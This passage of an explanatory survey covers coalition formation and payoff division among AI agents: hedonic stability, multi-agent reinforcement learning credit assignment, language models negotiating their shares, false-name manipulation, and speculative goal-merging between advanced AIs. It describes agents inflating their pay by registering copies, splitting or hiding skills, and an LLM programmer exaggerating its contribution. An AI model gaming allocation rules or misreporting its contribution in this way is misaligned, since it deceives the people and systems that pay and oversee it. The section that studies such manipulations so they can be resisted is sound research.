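Selfish agents may not stay in the best partition. In the four-agent example, agents 3 and 4 have 80 to share. If they take 40 each, agent 4 can leave to work with agent 1, and those two would earn 80 together instead of the 70 they get now. Agent 4 could also earn 45 alone. Only one division prevents every profitable departure. It gives 30 to agent 3 and 50 to agent 4, so each gets 5 more than it would earn alone.

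Agents cannot always bargain over shares, because a platform may fix their pay. They may also care about something they can't divide, such as how reliable their partners are. A hedonic game describes such cases. Each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to and does not care how the other agents are grouped. Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg introduced the idea in 1980, and theorists now use several tests of whether a partition is stable:

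- **Nash stability:** no agent would rather move to another existing coalition or work alone.
- **Individual stability:** no agent would rather make such a move to a coalition whose members would all accept it because none of them would be worse off.
- **Core stability:** no group of agents would all rather form a new coalition together.

The game of A, B and C becomes hedonic if every team has to split its earnings equally. Each agent then gets 40 in the grand coalition, while A and B get 45 each as a pair.

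| Partition | Nash stable? | Individually stable? | Core stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | Yes | Yes | No, A and B would leave together |
| A with B, C alone | No, C would join them | Yes, A and B would refuse C | Yes |

Under equal pay, C can't break up the pair by offering B a larger share. This stops the cycle of rival offers, but the agents earn 90 instead of 120.

If each coalition splits its value equally among its members, at least one core-stable partition always exists. One way to find it is to form the coalition with the highest value per member, because its members cannot do better elsewhere, and then repeat with the remaining agents. In the four-agent game, agent 4 works alone and gets 45, then agent 2 works alone and gets 40, and agents 1 and 3 form a pair and get 30 each. The total is 145, below the optimum of 150. The optimal partition is not stable because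 it pairs agent 4 with agent 3, which would give agent 4 only 40.

With other preferences, there may be no stable partition. Suppose agent X prefers Y to Z as a partner, Y prefers Z to X, and Z prefers X to Y. All three prefer either partner to working alone, and working alone to working as a trio. If X and Y are a pair, Y leaves for Z, which accepts because it is alone. Z then leaves Y for X, and X leaves Z for Y, which brings back the first pair. Both the mover and its new partner gain from each move, so none of the three pairs is individually stable or core stable. The trio also fails both tests because any member would rather work alone, and working separately fails them because any two agents would rather pair up. No partition is Nash stable either, since Nash stability is stricter than individual stability.

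A platform can stop the cycle by requiring an agent to get consent from both the coalition it leaves and the one it joins. X would then refuse to release Y. A stable partition always exists under this rule, because every permitted move benefits the mover and harms nobody, so the agents can never return to an earlier partition. However, agents can get stuck with partners they would like to leave.

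### Teams that change or overlap

Everything so far assumes a fixed list of agents with known values. Airiau points out that in practice agents enter and leave, new tasks appear, and a coalition's value and its members' competence may be uncertain.

A departure is easy to handle if the agents have kept the table from dynamic programming. If agent 3 leaves, the table shows that the other three can earn 120, for example with agents 1 and 4 as a pair and agent 2 alone. Without reorganising, they would earn 115. Reorganising is worthwhile only if it costs less than the 5 they gain, and it might not, since new partners may have to transfer files and explain unfinished work. An arrival takes more effort, because a fifth agent would bring 16 new coalition values to measure and 65 more cuts to evaluate.

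Uncertainty about values makes it hard to identify the best partition, but choosing the wrong one may lose little value. In the example, four partitions earn 145, only 5 less than the optimum, so small measurement errors could easily make one of them look best. The agents should still expect the partition they choose to earn somewhat less than estimated, because the one with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

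A partition also puts each agent in exactly one team, whereas a program can often work for several. When v(ABC) is 110, agents A, B and C earn more by spending half a day in each pair, as an earlier section showed. In 2010, Georgios Chalkiadakis and colleagues proposed a model of such overlapping coalitions, in which each agent divides its time or other resources among several teams.

Overlap complicates stability because partners in one coalition may react to what an agent does in another. Suppose A gets 25 for its half-day with B and 25 for its half-day with C, and a new agent, D, offers A 30 to take C's place. A's income rises from 50 to 55 if B carries on as before, but falls to 30 if B no longer trusts A and withdraws. The arrangement's stability therefore depends on how B would respond, which the characteristic function doesn't specify.

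### Proposals for networks of AI agents

Two proposals from 2026 apply coalition formation to language-model agents that use tools, but neither tests it on such agents. In Yang and Zhu's network model, an institution with a task lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading scans or checking insurance cover. It searches its immediate neighbours for a coalition that has all these capabilities and whose reward would cover its members' costs. If it finds none, it searches one step further out. It picks the qualifying coalition that requires the least effort.

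The procedure would run before any work starts, on top of the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which language models find and call outside tools. Yang and Zhu tested it on a simulated random network of 40 nodes, with a medical task that needed five capabilities. The search found a coalition of three nodes, all within two steps of the node that had the task. Its cost was 4.51 and its reward was 8.25. Coalitions became smaller as individual nodes gained more capabilities. The costs and rewards came from formulas that Yang and Zhu chose, so the test shows that the procedure can run but not that hospitals would benefit from it. The procedure may also be slow in a dense network, because it lists every candidate coalition nearby, and an institution with 30 neighbours could form about a billion.

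*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) proposes a faster rule. For each task, the system repeatedly adds the agent with the largest marginal contribution, and stops when that contribution no longer exceeds the cost of running the agent. Eslami tested the rule on 500 artificial tasks with eight simulated agents, few enough that the rule's choices could be compared with the best of all 256 possible selections.

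| Rule | Average number of agents used | Share of the best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Use all eight | 8.00 | 38.8% |
| Choose at random | 4.46 | 67.1% |
| Add the most useful agent until it no longer pays | 1.96 | 99.5% |
| Check every selection | 1.97 | 100% |

Eslami acknowledges that the set-up favoured small teams, since each simulated agent had one main skill and the scoring penalised duplicated work. The rule did much worse when certain pairs of agents earned a bonus for working together, achieving as little as 66% of the best result. Because it considers one agent at a time, it can miss agents that are valuable only in combination. For example, if a programmer and a tester produce nothing separately and 10 together, and each costs 1 to run, the rule never selects either of them.

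Errors in the estimated values did less damage. With the largest errors Eslami tried, the rule chose the best team in 3.5% of tasks, down from 87.5% without errors, but it achieved 79% of the best possible result.

Eslami leaves open whether the agents in this model would have a stable way to share their earnings. Because the model assumes diminishing returns, the grand coalition has no stable division (its core is empty) unless the agents' contributions don't overlap at all. For example, two agents with overlapping skills might earn 10 each alone but only 12 together, and no division of 12 gives both of them 10.

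Both proposals choose one coalition for one task and leave everyone else idle, so neither produces a full partition of the agents. This can cause problems when two tasks arrive together. Suppose either agent 1 or agent 2 could do the first task, but only agent 2 could do the second. A system that handles the tasks one at a time may give the first to agent 2 because it is slightly cheaper, leaving no one for the second. Yang and Zhu leave simultaneous tasks to future work, and Eslami does the same with coalitions that change during a task.

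## How is a team's reward credited to each learning agent?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents often have to learn from a single reward for the whole team. Suppose two agents each try a new action, and one action raises the reward by 3 while the other lowers it by 5. Both agents see the reward fall by 2, so both become less likely to repeat their actions, including the agent whose action helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as teams grow.

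One remedy is to credit each agent with the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces these difference rewards to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer from 2001. In practice "without it" usually means that the agent does some default action instead, such as standing still. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) gives the formula

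Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, a with agent i's action replaced by the default),

where s is the situation and a lists every agent's action. The agent's own choice affects only the first term, so any change that raises its difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount.

Another remedy is Shapley credit, which gives each agent its Shapley value. Two one-step games show how the rules differ when both agents work.

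| Game | Difference rewards | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|
| The team earns 10 only if both agents work | 10 each | 5 each |
| The team earns 10 if either agent works | 0 each | 5 each |

Shapley credit adds up to 10 in both games, while difference rewards add up to 20 in one and 0 in the other. Difference rewards can help the agents learn even though they don't add up to the team's reward. Suppose each agent that works reduces the team's reward by 1. In the game where either agent is enough, the team then gets 9 with one worker and 8 with two. If both work, each has a difference reward of −1, which signals that one should stop. Shapley credit gives each of them 4 for working and 0 for idling, so both keep working.

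Suppose the job needs both agents and agent 2 works with probability p. If agent 1 works, the team's expected reward changes by 10p − 1, so agent 1 should work whenever p is above 10%. Agent 1's expected difference reward is also 10p − 1, but its expected Shapley credit is only 5p − 1, which discourages it from working when p is below 20%.

### A learning signal or a payment

In a team with one goal, credit is only a signal that speeds up learning. The designer can give the agents 20 points of credit for a reward of 10, because the credit doesn't have to come out of the reward and the agents cannot leave if they dislike their share.

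Among self-interested agents, credit is a payment that has to add up to what the team earned and keep the members in the team. In the game of A, B and C, where the team earns 120, the difference rewards are 50, 40 and 30, which is the only division in the core. But difference rewards don't always add up. If the three earned 130 together, their difference rewards would be 60, 50 and 40, which is 20 more than the team earned. Shapley credit always adds up, but in the original game A and B would do better by leaving together.

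Most of the methods below produce learning signals, although their designers often describe them in terms of fairness and stability.

### Predicting what would have happened

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) notes that difference rewards require an extra simulation for each agent. Its method, COMA, instead uses a critic, a neural network that learns to predict the team's future reward, Q, from the situation and all the agents' actions. The agents need the critic only during training and afterwards act on their own observations.

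COMA also avoids having to choose a default action. It compares what the agent did with the average of what it might have done:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a′),

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions and πᵢ(a′) is the probability that it chooses a′. Suppose the job needs both agents, agent 2 is working and agent 1 works half the time. The average is then 5, so agent 1 gets a credit of 5 for working and −5 for idling. Once it works 90% of the time, the credit for working falls to 1, because there is little left to learn. The average does not depend on which action the agent actually took, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the expected direction of learning.

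COMA bases each agent's credit only on what its teammates are currently doing. If both agents are idle, neither gets credit for trying to work alone. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that COMA may therefore never reach the best joint plan. Even so, *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes counterfactual baselines of this kind as widely used.

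Value decomposition instead splits the predicted team reward into a value for each agent. VDN, an early version, assumes that the team's value is the sum of these individual values, so the agents maximise it when each picks the action with its own highest value. But no such sum can describe a job that earns a reward of 10 if both agents work and 0 otherwise. The values for "both work" and "both idle" would have to add up to 10, and those for the two cases with one worker to 0, but both totals contain the same four numbers, which are each agent's values for working and for idling.

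QMIX uses a neural network to combine the individual values, which allows more complicated relationships between them and the team's value. It still assumes that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. That assumption fails when two agents have to carry a table from opposite ends, because the better end for one depends on where the other stands.

*Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (2020) combines COMA's comparison with a decomposed critic, which is a weighted sum with one term per agent. The teammates' terms cancel in the comparison, so each agent's credit depends only on its own term. Teammates who try new actions therefore add no noise to that credit, but the weighted sum cannot represent how the agents' actions interact.

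### Critics based on the Shapley value

COMA credits each agent for what it adds to the full team. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) instead uses an approximate Shapley value, which also counts what the agent adds to smaller coalitions.

*SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) learns a value for each agent without evaluating the coalitions one by one. It adds these values up, much as VDN does, but rescales the value of any action that is not the agent's current best. When every agent acts optimally, they all receive equal credit. In the game of A, B and C, each would receive 40, whereas their Shapley values are 45, 40 and 35.

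Wang and colleagues also claim that their Shapley credit lies in the core if the game is convex. However, the condition they state for convexity only guarantees that a game is superadditive. The game of A, B and C meets this condition, yet its Shapley value is outside the core. This would matter if SHAQ's credits were payments. For training, how well the agents learn matters more, and SHAQ's results in later tests were mixed.

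### Giving credit to groups

A joint action can fail even when part of it was good. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents try a joint action that turns out 2 worse than usual. The critic predicts that the team would have done 5 better than usual if agents 2 and 3 had made the same moves while agent 1 behaved normally.

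Their method, CORA, calculates such an advantage for each coalition. The agents' credits must add up to the advantage of the full joint action, here −2, and every coalition must receive at least its own advantage minus ε. CORA makes ε as small as it can, as in the least core, with a small penalty for very uneven credits. Leaving out that penalty, the example gives these results:

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
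|---|---|---|---|
| Same credit for everyone | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley credit | −1.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Smallest possible ε | −3.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Only the last rule encourages both agent 2 and agent 3 to repeat their moves. Here, the core constraint keeps one agent's mistake from making the others abandon a promising combination of moves, rather than stopping agents from leaving the coalition.

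Ji and colleagues tested CORA on six families of tasks, including simulated robots, football and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle and sees only its surroundings. On five StarCraft maps, CORA learned faster and won more often than MAPPO and HAPPO, two standard methods that give every agent the same credit. It also did best on four of five robot tasks, with HAPPO slightly ahead on the fifth. The paper gives learning curves but no table of final scores, so the size of the gains is hard to state precisely.

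CORA requires considerable extra computation. By default, it evaluates about half of all coalitions, which is 127 for a team of eight. With two critics and the 64 samples per coalition used for StarCraft, that comes to about 16,000 predictions for each step of experience, whereas COMA needs one pass through its critic per agent. Evaluating fewer coalitions may be enough. In a game with five agents, CORA remained competitive when it evaluated 10 of the 30 coalitions smaller than the full team, although evaluating more generally helped, especially early in training.

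Li and colleagues designed their nucleolus-based method for tasks that agents should divide among small groups. A network estimates what each coalition could earn. A coalition's excess is this estimate minus the coalition's credit, and training penalises the largest excess. Because it ignores the smaller excesses, the method is closer to the least core than to the nucleolus.

The researchers compared the method with VDN, QMIX, a weighted version of QMIX and SHAQ. The table shows approximate final win rates on six StarCraft maps, listed by the number of units on each side.

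| Map | Nucleolus | VDN | QMIX | Weighted QMIX | SHAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 5 | 100% | 85% | 80% | 100% | 45% |
| 2 against 64 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 against 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | under 60% |
| 5 against 6 | 100% | under 40% | 100% | under 40% | 70% |
| 8 against 9 | 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 against 24 | over 90% | 80% | under 20% | under 20% | under 20% |

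The nucleolus method's clearest gains in final win rate are on the last two maps. With five units against six, QMIX eventually matched it but learned more slowly. In a game where eight predators chase four prey, the nucleolus method learned quickly, but QMIX had the best final result.

Li and colleagues warn that agents without a fair share may leave their coalitions, but StarCraft units cannot leave their team. The wins are therefore evidence that the signal helps agents learn, but they do not show whether it would keep agents together if they could leave. The researchers leave the method's computational demands to future work. They also used different StarCraft baselines from CORA's, so the results do not show which method is better.

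### Language models that negotiate their shares

A designer can also give language models credit that exists only in training, so it does not have to come out of anyone's earnings. In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) have several models work on a task one after another. Each model's reward includes a share of the final score, minus a deduction for its own effort, so it could gain by leaving the effort to others. The researchers add a training bonus that grows with both the model's own score and the final one, and prove that, under their assumptions, making an effort is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

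Models that work for different owners need actual payments, especially since Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) lets such models negotiate the payments themselves in a two-stage process.

Before acting, each agent roughly estimates what the team could earn by cooperating. It then judges whether its planned action would help or harm the others, without putting a number on the effect. An agent that would help can ask for payment, and one that would do harm should offer compensation. The agents announce their plans, propose transfers with reasons, and accept, reject or counter each proposal.

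After the task, each agent adds up the team's rewards, estimates what the team would have earned without it, and uses this estimate to claim a share. The agents then negotiate again until they agree on a division.

The first test is an escape game for two agents, both using the model DeepSeek-V3. If one pulls a lever and the other goes to the door, the first loses 1 and the second gains 10. If both choose the same action, each loses 1. To split the total of 9 equally, the agent at the door must transfer 5.5 to the other, leaving each with 4.5. Agents that could not negotiate always failed, and ordinary negotiation worked only occasionally. With the first stage alone, the agents cooperated but often divided the gains unequally. The full process brought the division close to 4.5 each. When one agent goes to the door, the other loses 1 whether or not it pulls the lever, so the game mainly tests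 whether the agents can agree on who gets the 10.

In the second test, four heroes have ten turns to defeat a boss. An attack earns a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the boss's fire earns only 0.5, even though the team needs all three. The researchers ran three games at each of three difficulty levels. Judging by their damage totals, heroes with ordinary negotiation never dealt enough damage to win. With the full process, they dealt enough in eight of nine games, largely because they shared the job of drawing fire.

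Hua and colleagues also compared the shares the heroes agreed on with "expected" shares. The table shows the average gap in percentage points and the gap an equal split would have left.

| Difficulty | Full process | First stage only | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Level 2 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Level 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The full process came closest at every level, but at level 2 it was barely better than giving everyone 25%.

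The third test used ChatDev, a simulated software company in which models play six roles, from chief executive to programmer. The models built a body-mass calculator and a painting app, then negotiated over the reward. The researchers compared each role's share with a range based on its code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Seven of the twelve shares fell within these ranges, some of which were wide. The largest miss was in the calculator project, where the chief technology officer received 25%, well above the maximum of 11.7% in its range. The programmer also received 25%, below its minimum of 30.9%.

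### Can a model judge its own contribution?

These results are weak evidence of whether a model can estimate its own marginal contribution. The "expected" shares in the boss game match each hero's share of the total points for damage, healing and drawing fire. The heroes were told to consider the same things, so a small gap shows mainly that they could weigh a list of visible achievements.

An agent's marginal contribution depends on what would have happened without it, which the record of a single game doesn't show. In each of the eight games with enough damage to win, the boss would have survived if any one hero had been missing and the other three had acted the same way. On that assumption, every hero was necessary, and the Shapley value would split the reward for victory equally. But three heroes might still have won by changing their tactics or using more turns. Finding out would require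 playing the game again without the fourth hero.

The second-stage formula, as Hua and colleagues give it, has a separate problem. It uses only an agent's contribution to the full team, so it is just the difference reward. In the one-step games, two agents following it would each claim 10 when the job needs both, and nothing when either is enough. Such claims may not add up to what the team earned, so the negotiation has to correct them.

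Agents also have a reason to exaggerate when their estimates affect their pay. In the painting-app project, the programmer asked for 40%, arguing that "without me, no app exists", and settled for 35%. An agent in any essential role could make the same argument. Running the task again without each agent would give more reliable evidence, but would require an extra run for each one.

Even accurate estimates might not keep a team together. In none of the three tests could some of the agents leave and work as a smaller team. The programmer and the code reviewer together received 60% of the reward for the painting app. If a client would pay them 70% of the same fee to build it without the other four roles, they would earn more by leaving.

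## What happens when an agent can copy, split or hide itself?

Every rule for dividing earnings starts from a list of agents. On an open network, one owner can register the same program twice, or two owners can register their programs as one. Either step changes the list and can change the shares even if nobody does any more work.

The characteristic function gives no values for parts of an agent, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent splits. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) therefore attaches value to skills, which can include resources. In its model, each agent declares its skills to an organiser, who knows what any set of skills would earn and divides the money. An agent can't claim a skill it lacks, because the others would find out when they asked it to use that skill. But it can spread its skills over several false names,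 pose with other agents as a single agent, or hide a skill.

Suppose a job needs three skills, a, b and c. Agent 1 has a, and agent 2 has b and c. Neither can do the job alone, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2 of the fee. If agent 2 registers b and c under separate names, the organiser sees three equally necessary agents and pays each 1/3, so agent 2 collects 2/3 in total.

Agents can also gain by posing as one. Suppose the job needs skill a and either b or c, and three agents have one of these skills each. This is again the market with one buyer and two sellers, so the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the agent with a and 1/6 to each of the others. If the agents with b and c pose as one, the organiser sees two necessary agents and pays each 1/2, so the pair's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Under the nucleolus, it would rise from 0 to 1/2.

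### When extra names pay

Both examples follow a general pattern. Suppose an agent faces one essential partner and appears under k names. If the job needs all k parts, the agent controls k of the k + 1 equally necessary players and gets k/(k + 1). If the k names are interchangeable copies and any one is enough, the partner completes the job unless it arrives first. The partner therefore gets k/(k + 1) and the copies share 1/(k + 1).

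| Names used | Share if every part is necessary | Share if any one copy is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/11 |

Splitting pays when the parts are complements, which are worthless without one another. Merging pays when they are substitutes, which can replace one another.

Copying itself helps an agent more against a rival than against an essential partner. Suppose two agents can each do the whole job alone. The Shapley value gives each 1/2, but if one of them registers a copy, there are three interchangeable agents, and the agent that copied itself collects 2/3. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proved that in any game with diminishing returns, adding a copy that does no extra work never lowers an agent's total Shapley value and can raise it.

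An agent may face a partner and a rival at once. If one of the two sellers in the market adds a second name, its two names together still receive 1/6. The other seller's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12, and the buyer's share rises by 1/12.

### An impossibility theorem

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no rule can meet three conditions together:

- Agents who add the same value to every coalition get equal pay.
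- The rule distributes everything the group earns.
- No agent can gain by using false names.

The proof uses only the job with three necessary skills. For this job, the first two conditions require a payment of 1/2 each when there are two agents and 1/3 each when there are three. Agent 2 can therefore raise its total pay from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting into two agents. The theorem thus covers any rule that meets the first two conditions, including the Shapley value and the nucleolus.

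One way to keep copying from being profitable is to drop the requirement that payments add up to the full fee. Han and colleagues showed that in a game with diminishing returns, an agent's total payment under the Banzhaf index does not change when it adds one copy. In the game with a rival, each agent gets 1/2 of the fee. If one of them adds a copy, each of the three names gets 1/4, so the copying agent still gets 1/2 in total. But the three payments add up to only 3/4 of the fee. Scaling them up to the full fee would give each name 1/3 and make copying profitable again.

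### Paying skills instead of agents

Another solution is to pay for each skill, whatever name it is declared under. Regrouping the skills under different names then doesn't change the payments. In the first example, each skill earns 1/3, so agent 2 gets 2/3 without cheating. The drawback is that agent 1 gets half as much as agent 2, although both are equally necessary.

Paying for skills also gives agents a reason to hide them. Suppose the job needs skill a and either b or c, and agent 2 has both b and c. The organiser pays 1/6 for each of agent 2's skills, or 1/3 in total. If agent 2 declares only b, then a and b both appear necessary, and the organiser pays 1/2 for b. The group also won't know that it could use c if b fails.

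The anonymity-proof core, introduced by Yokoo and colleagues, removes this incentive. The organiser chooses in advance a division for every set of skills that agents might declare, such that no group of skills could do better by leaving. It must also choose these divisions so that no agent gains by declaring fewer skills. In the example, the organiser can always give the whole fee to a. Agent 2 then gains nothing by hiding c, but it also gets nothing when its only skill is b, even though the job cannot go ahead without b.

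With four or more skills, there may be no suitable set of divisions, even if every set of skills has a core of its own. A relaxed version, the least anonymity-proof core, always exists, but some groups may then gain by leaving. Finding even one solution takes a lot of computation. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) uses a linear program with about n × 2ⁿ variables for n skills, which is 32 billion for thirty skills.

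Their alternative starts from the Shapley values of all the skills that could turn up. When agents declare only some of these, the organiser divides what those skills earn in proportion to the original values. In the example, the values are 2/3 for a and 1/6 each for b and c. If agent 2 hides c, the organiser splits the fee between a and b in the ratio 4 to 1, so agent 2 gets 1/5 instead of the 1/3 it would get by declaring both its skills. An agent can never gain by hiding a skill under this rule, because doing so cannot increase the group's earnings or the agent's fraction of them.

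This rule takes little more computation than the ordinary Shapley value, but it too can pay equally necessary skills unequally. An agent that really has only b also gets 1/5, although b is as necessary as a when nobody has c. The payment depends on a skill that is merely on the organiser's list. In tests on random games with up to 12 skills, about a tenth of the money went to different skills than under the ordinary Shapley value.

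The null player axiom also has to be dropped. Suppose skills a and b can do a job worth 1, and so can c and d. An agent with a, b and c could hide c. That would make d useless, so the axiom would give d nothing, and a and b would collect the whole 1. To remove the incentive to hide c, the organiser has to pay the agent at least 1 when it declares all three skills. The same argument applies to any three of the four skills. Adding up the four cases counts each skill three times, so the payments would have to total at least 4/3, which is more than the job is worth.

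### Splitting votes

In a weighted voting game, the same split can raise or lower an agent's payoff, depending on the total weight required. Suppose two agents have 5 units of computing power each and a job needs 10. Each agent gets 1/2 of the payoff. If one splits into five agents with 1 unit each, all six agents are needed, and the five together get 5/6. If the job needs only 6 units, the other agent can complete it with any one of the five, so the five together get only 1/6.

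Bachrach and Elkind (2008), in *Divide and Conquer*, calculated how much an agent can gain or lose under the Shapley value by using two names. In a game with n agents, its share can rise by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2, or fall by a factor of up to (n + 1)/2, which is 5.5 for ten agents.

An agent that doesn't know the others' weights therefore takes a risk by splitting. Even if it knows them, it faces an NP-hard problem in deciding whether any split would benefit it. Bachrach and Elkind do not consider this difficulty enough protection against splitting, because a program can try every split in reasonable time when the weights are small whole numbers and the agent uses only a few names.

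### Copying software

Yokoo and colleagues assumed that every skill is unique, so an agent cannot declare the same skill under two names, and they left multiple copies of a skill for later research. Copying a program duplicates all its skills, so that assumption often fails for AI agents. When it fails, paying for skills no longer deters agents from using false names. In the game with a rival, an agent that declares its skill twice collects 2/3 whether the organiser pays agents or skills.

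A copy with its own computing time may be able to do a second job, and it is reasonable to pay for that work. The organiser has to distinguish such copies from those that add only a name.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, simulated a market where eight sellers supplied training data and the Shapley value set their pay. A seller that divided its data among three accounts raised its total pay by 60%, or by 74% if it also duplicated data. The researchers then grouped near-identical examples and paid for each group only once. Splitting with duplicates now earned the seller 4% less than honest selling, but splitting without duplicates still earned about 61% more, because the accounts had no data in common. Knowing who owned the accounts removed that gain. A looser similarity test increased the gain to 84%, because it grouped data from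 independent sellers.

Similar answers are also an unreliable sign that agents work for the same party. Two copies of a model may give identical answers while working for different firms, and one owner can tell two copies to answer differently. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) similarly argues that identical reports can come from independent observations and very different reports from a single observation. An organiser who sees only the reports cannot always tell whether they come from independent observations.

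### What identity schemes would prevent

In a Sybil attack, one participant creates many identities. This differs from impersonation, in which an attacker poses as somebody else's agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a system in which digital signatures prevent impersonation, but an owner can still register a thousand valid agents. The system relies on the cost of registration to limit their number.

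Burnat and Davidson's formulas show how a fee for extra names would limit splitting. If an agent with one essential partner on a $100 job splits into parts that are all needed for the job, its second name raises its total share by $16.67, its third by $8.33 and its fourth by $5. A fee of $6 for each extra name would make it stop at three. But if it pays the fee only once per name and uses the names for a thousand jobs, the fee will hardly matter. A fee high enough to deter splitting could also keep out small, honest agents.

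Reputation systems can make new identities less useful. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for shared knowledge bases, each new identity starts with very little influence and has to earn more. Thousands of new identities could still outweigh established agents, so the proposal also calls for limits on how fast anyone can create them. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) carries an operator's bad record over to any agent it registers again, so discarding an identity after cheating is pointless. It is not yet known how well this system would withstand a determined attack.

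A stricter approach ties agents to people. Some systems already check that each account belongs to a different human, for example with biometrics. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that these checks do not work for AI agents, which have no bodies and cost almost nothing to duplicate, and that no current standard lets anyone count agents as distinct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, also lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that controls depend on. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) groups an agent with all the copies and sub-agents that act under its authority, and makes one person responsible for them.

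With reliable links of this kind, an organiser could pay owners instead of agents. In the job with three necessary skills, agent 2's owner would get 1/2 no matter how many names it used. The owner could still pay other people to register agents on its behalf, which would be profitable if they charged less than the extra name earned. It could also set up subsidiaries, which have their own legal identities, so the organiser would have to decide whether to count them separately.

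Paying owners does not stop them from merging or hiding skills. For example, two sellers can merge into one company and raise their joint share from 1/3 to 1/2.

Linking agents to owners also doesn't reveal whether the agents have goals of their own. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates AI agents by their goals. It compares AIs to identical twins. If each twin cares only about herself, the law has to punish the one who did wrong. But if both are content as long as either succeeds, punishing one will not deter them, and the law should treat them as a single agent.

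Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and make contracts, but only through actions that carry its digital certificate. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste the A-corp's money or computing time. A-corps that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt, and the survivors would each act like one agent with consistent goals.

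This is a prediction about institutions that do not yet exist. Even if it is right, copies that share a goal could run two A-corps with different human owners. A register of owners would then list two players, although the copies might bargain as one.

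## Could advanced agents merge their goals instead of dividing the gains?

Agents with different goals might also agree to adopt a single compromise goal and then bargain as one. The writer Scott Alexander described such a deal in an essay that LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes at length. In his example, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens have built one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two fought when they met, each would risk destruction, both would spend resources on weapons, a costly victory could leave the winner exposed to someone else, and the loser might wreck everything in defeat. Fighting would also be pointless if both could predict the winner.

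A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI could sign a treaty that divides the universe between them. Alexander suggests another option, now called a value handshake. If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a conflict and both sides know it, they can rewrite themselves as a single AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The new AI could put each resource to its best use without any trading, and it would present a united front to any third party.

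Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, had already made an economic case for merging. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they must pay for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but leaves the owners with managers and staff who have interests of their own. Two AIs could avoid this conflict of interest by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and handing it everything they own. They would have to check its goal only once, while building it. Dai concluded that a whole society of AIs might merge into one.

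### What peace is worth

Suppose two AIs, A and B, could fight a war that A would win with probability 0.6 and that would destroy 20% of the resources at stake. If both value resources in proportion to the amount, A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original resources from fighting, and B can expect 0.32. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is therefore better for both.

A split of 0.6 and 0.4, in proportion to the agents' chances of winning, is in this range. A split of 0.58 and 0.42, which gives each agent half of the 0.2 they save by not fighting, is also in it. These savings give the agents a reason to avoid war but not yet a reason to merge, because a treaty that divides the resources would save just as much.

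### Why a weighted sum?

The usual proposal for a merged agent's goal is a weighted sum of the original agents' utility functions. It rests on the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) states the theorem with two conditions. The individuals and whoever judges on their behalf must all rank gambles by expected utility, and the judge must respect any preference that the individuals share.

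Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. Measure each agent's utility from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and let the joint agent's utility be 0 when both get their worst. Now take an outcome that A values at a and B values at b, and compare two coin tosses:

- Heads brings this outcome, and tails brings the worst for both.
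- Heads gives A its a and B its worst, and tails gives B its b and A its worst.

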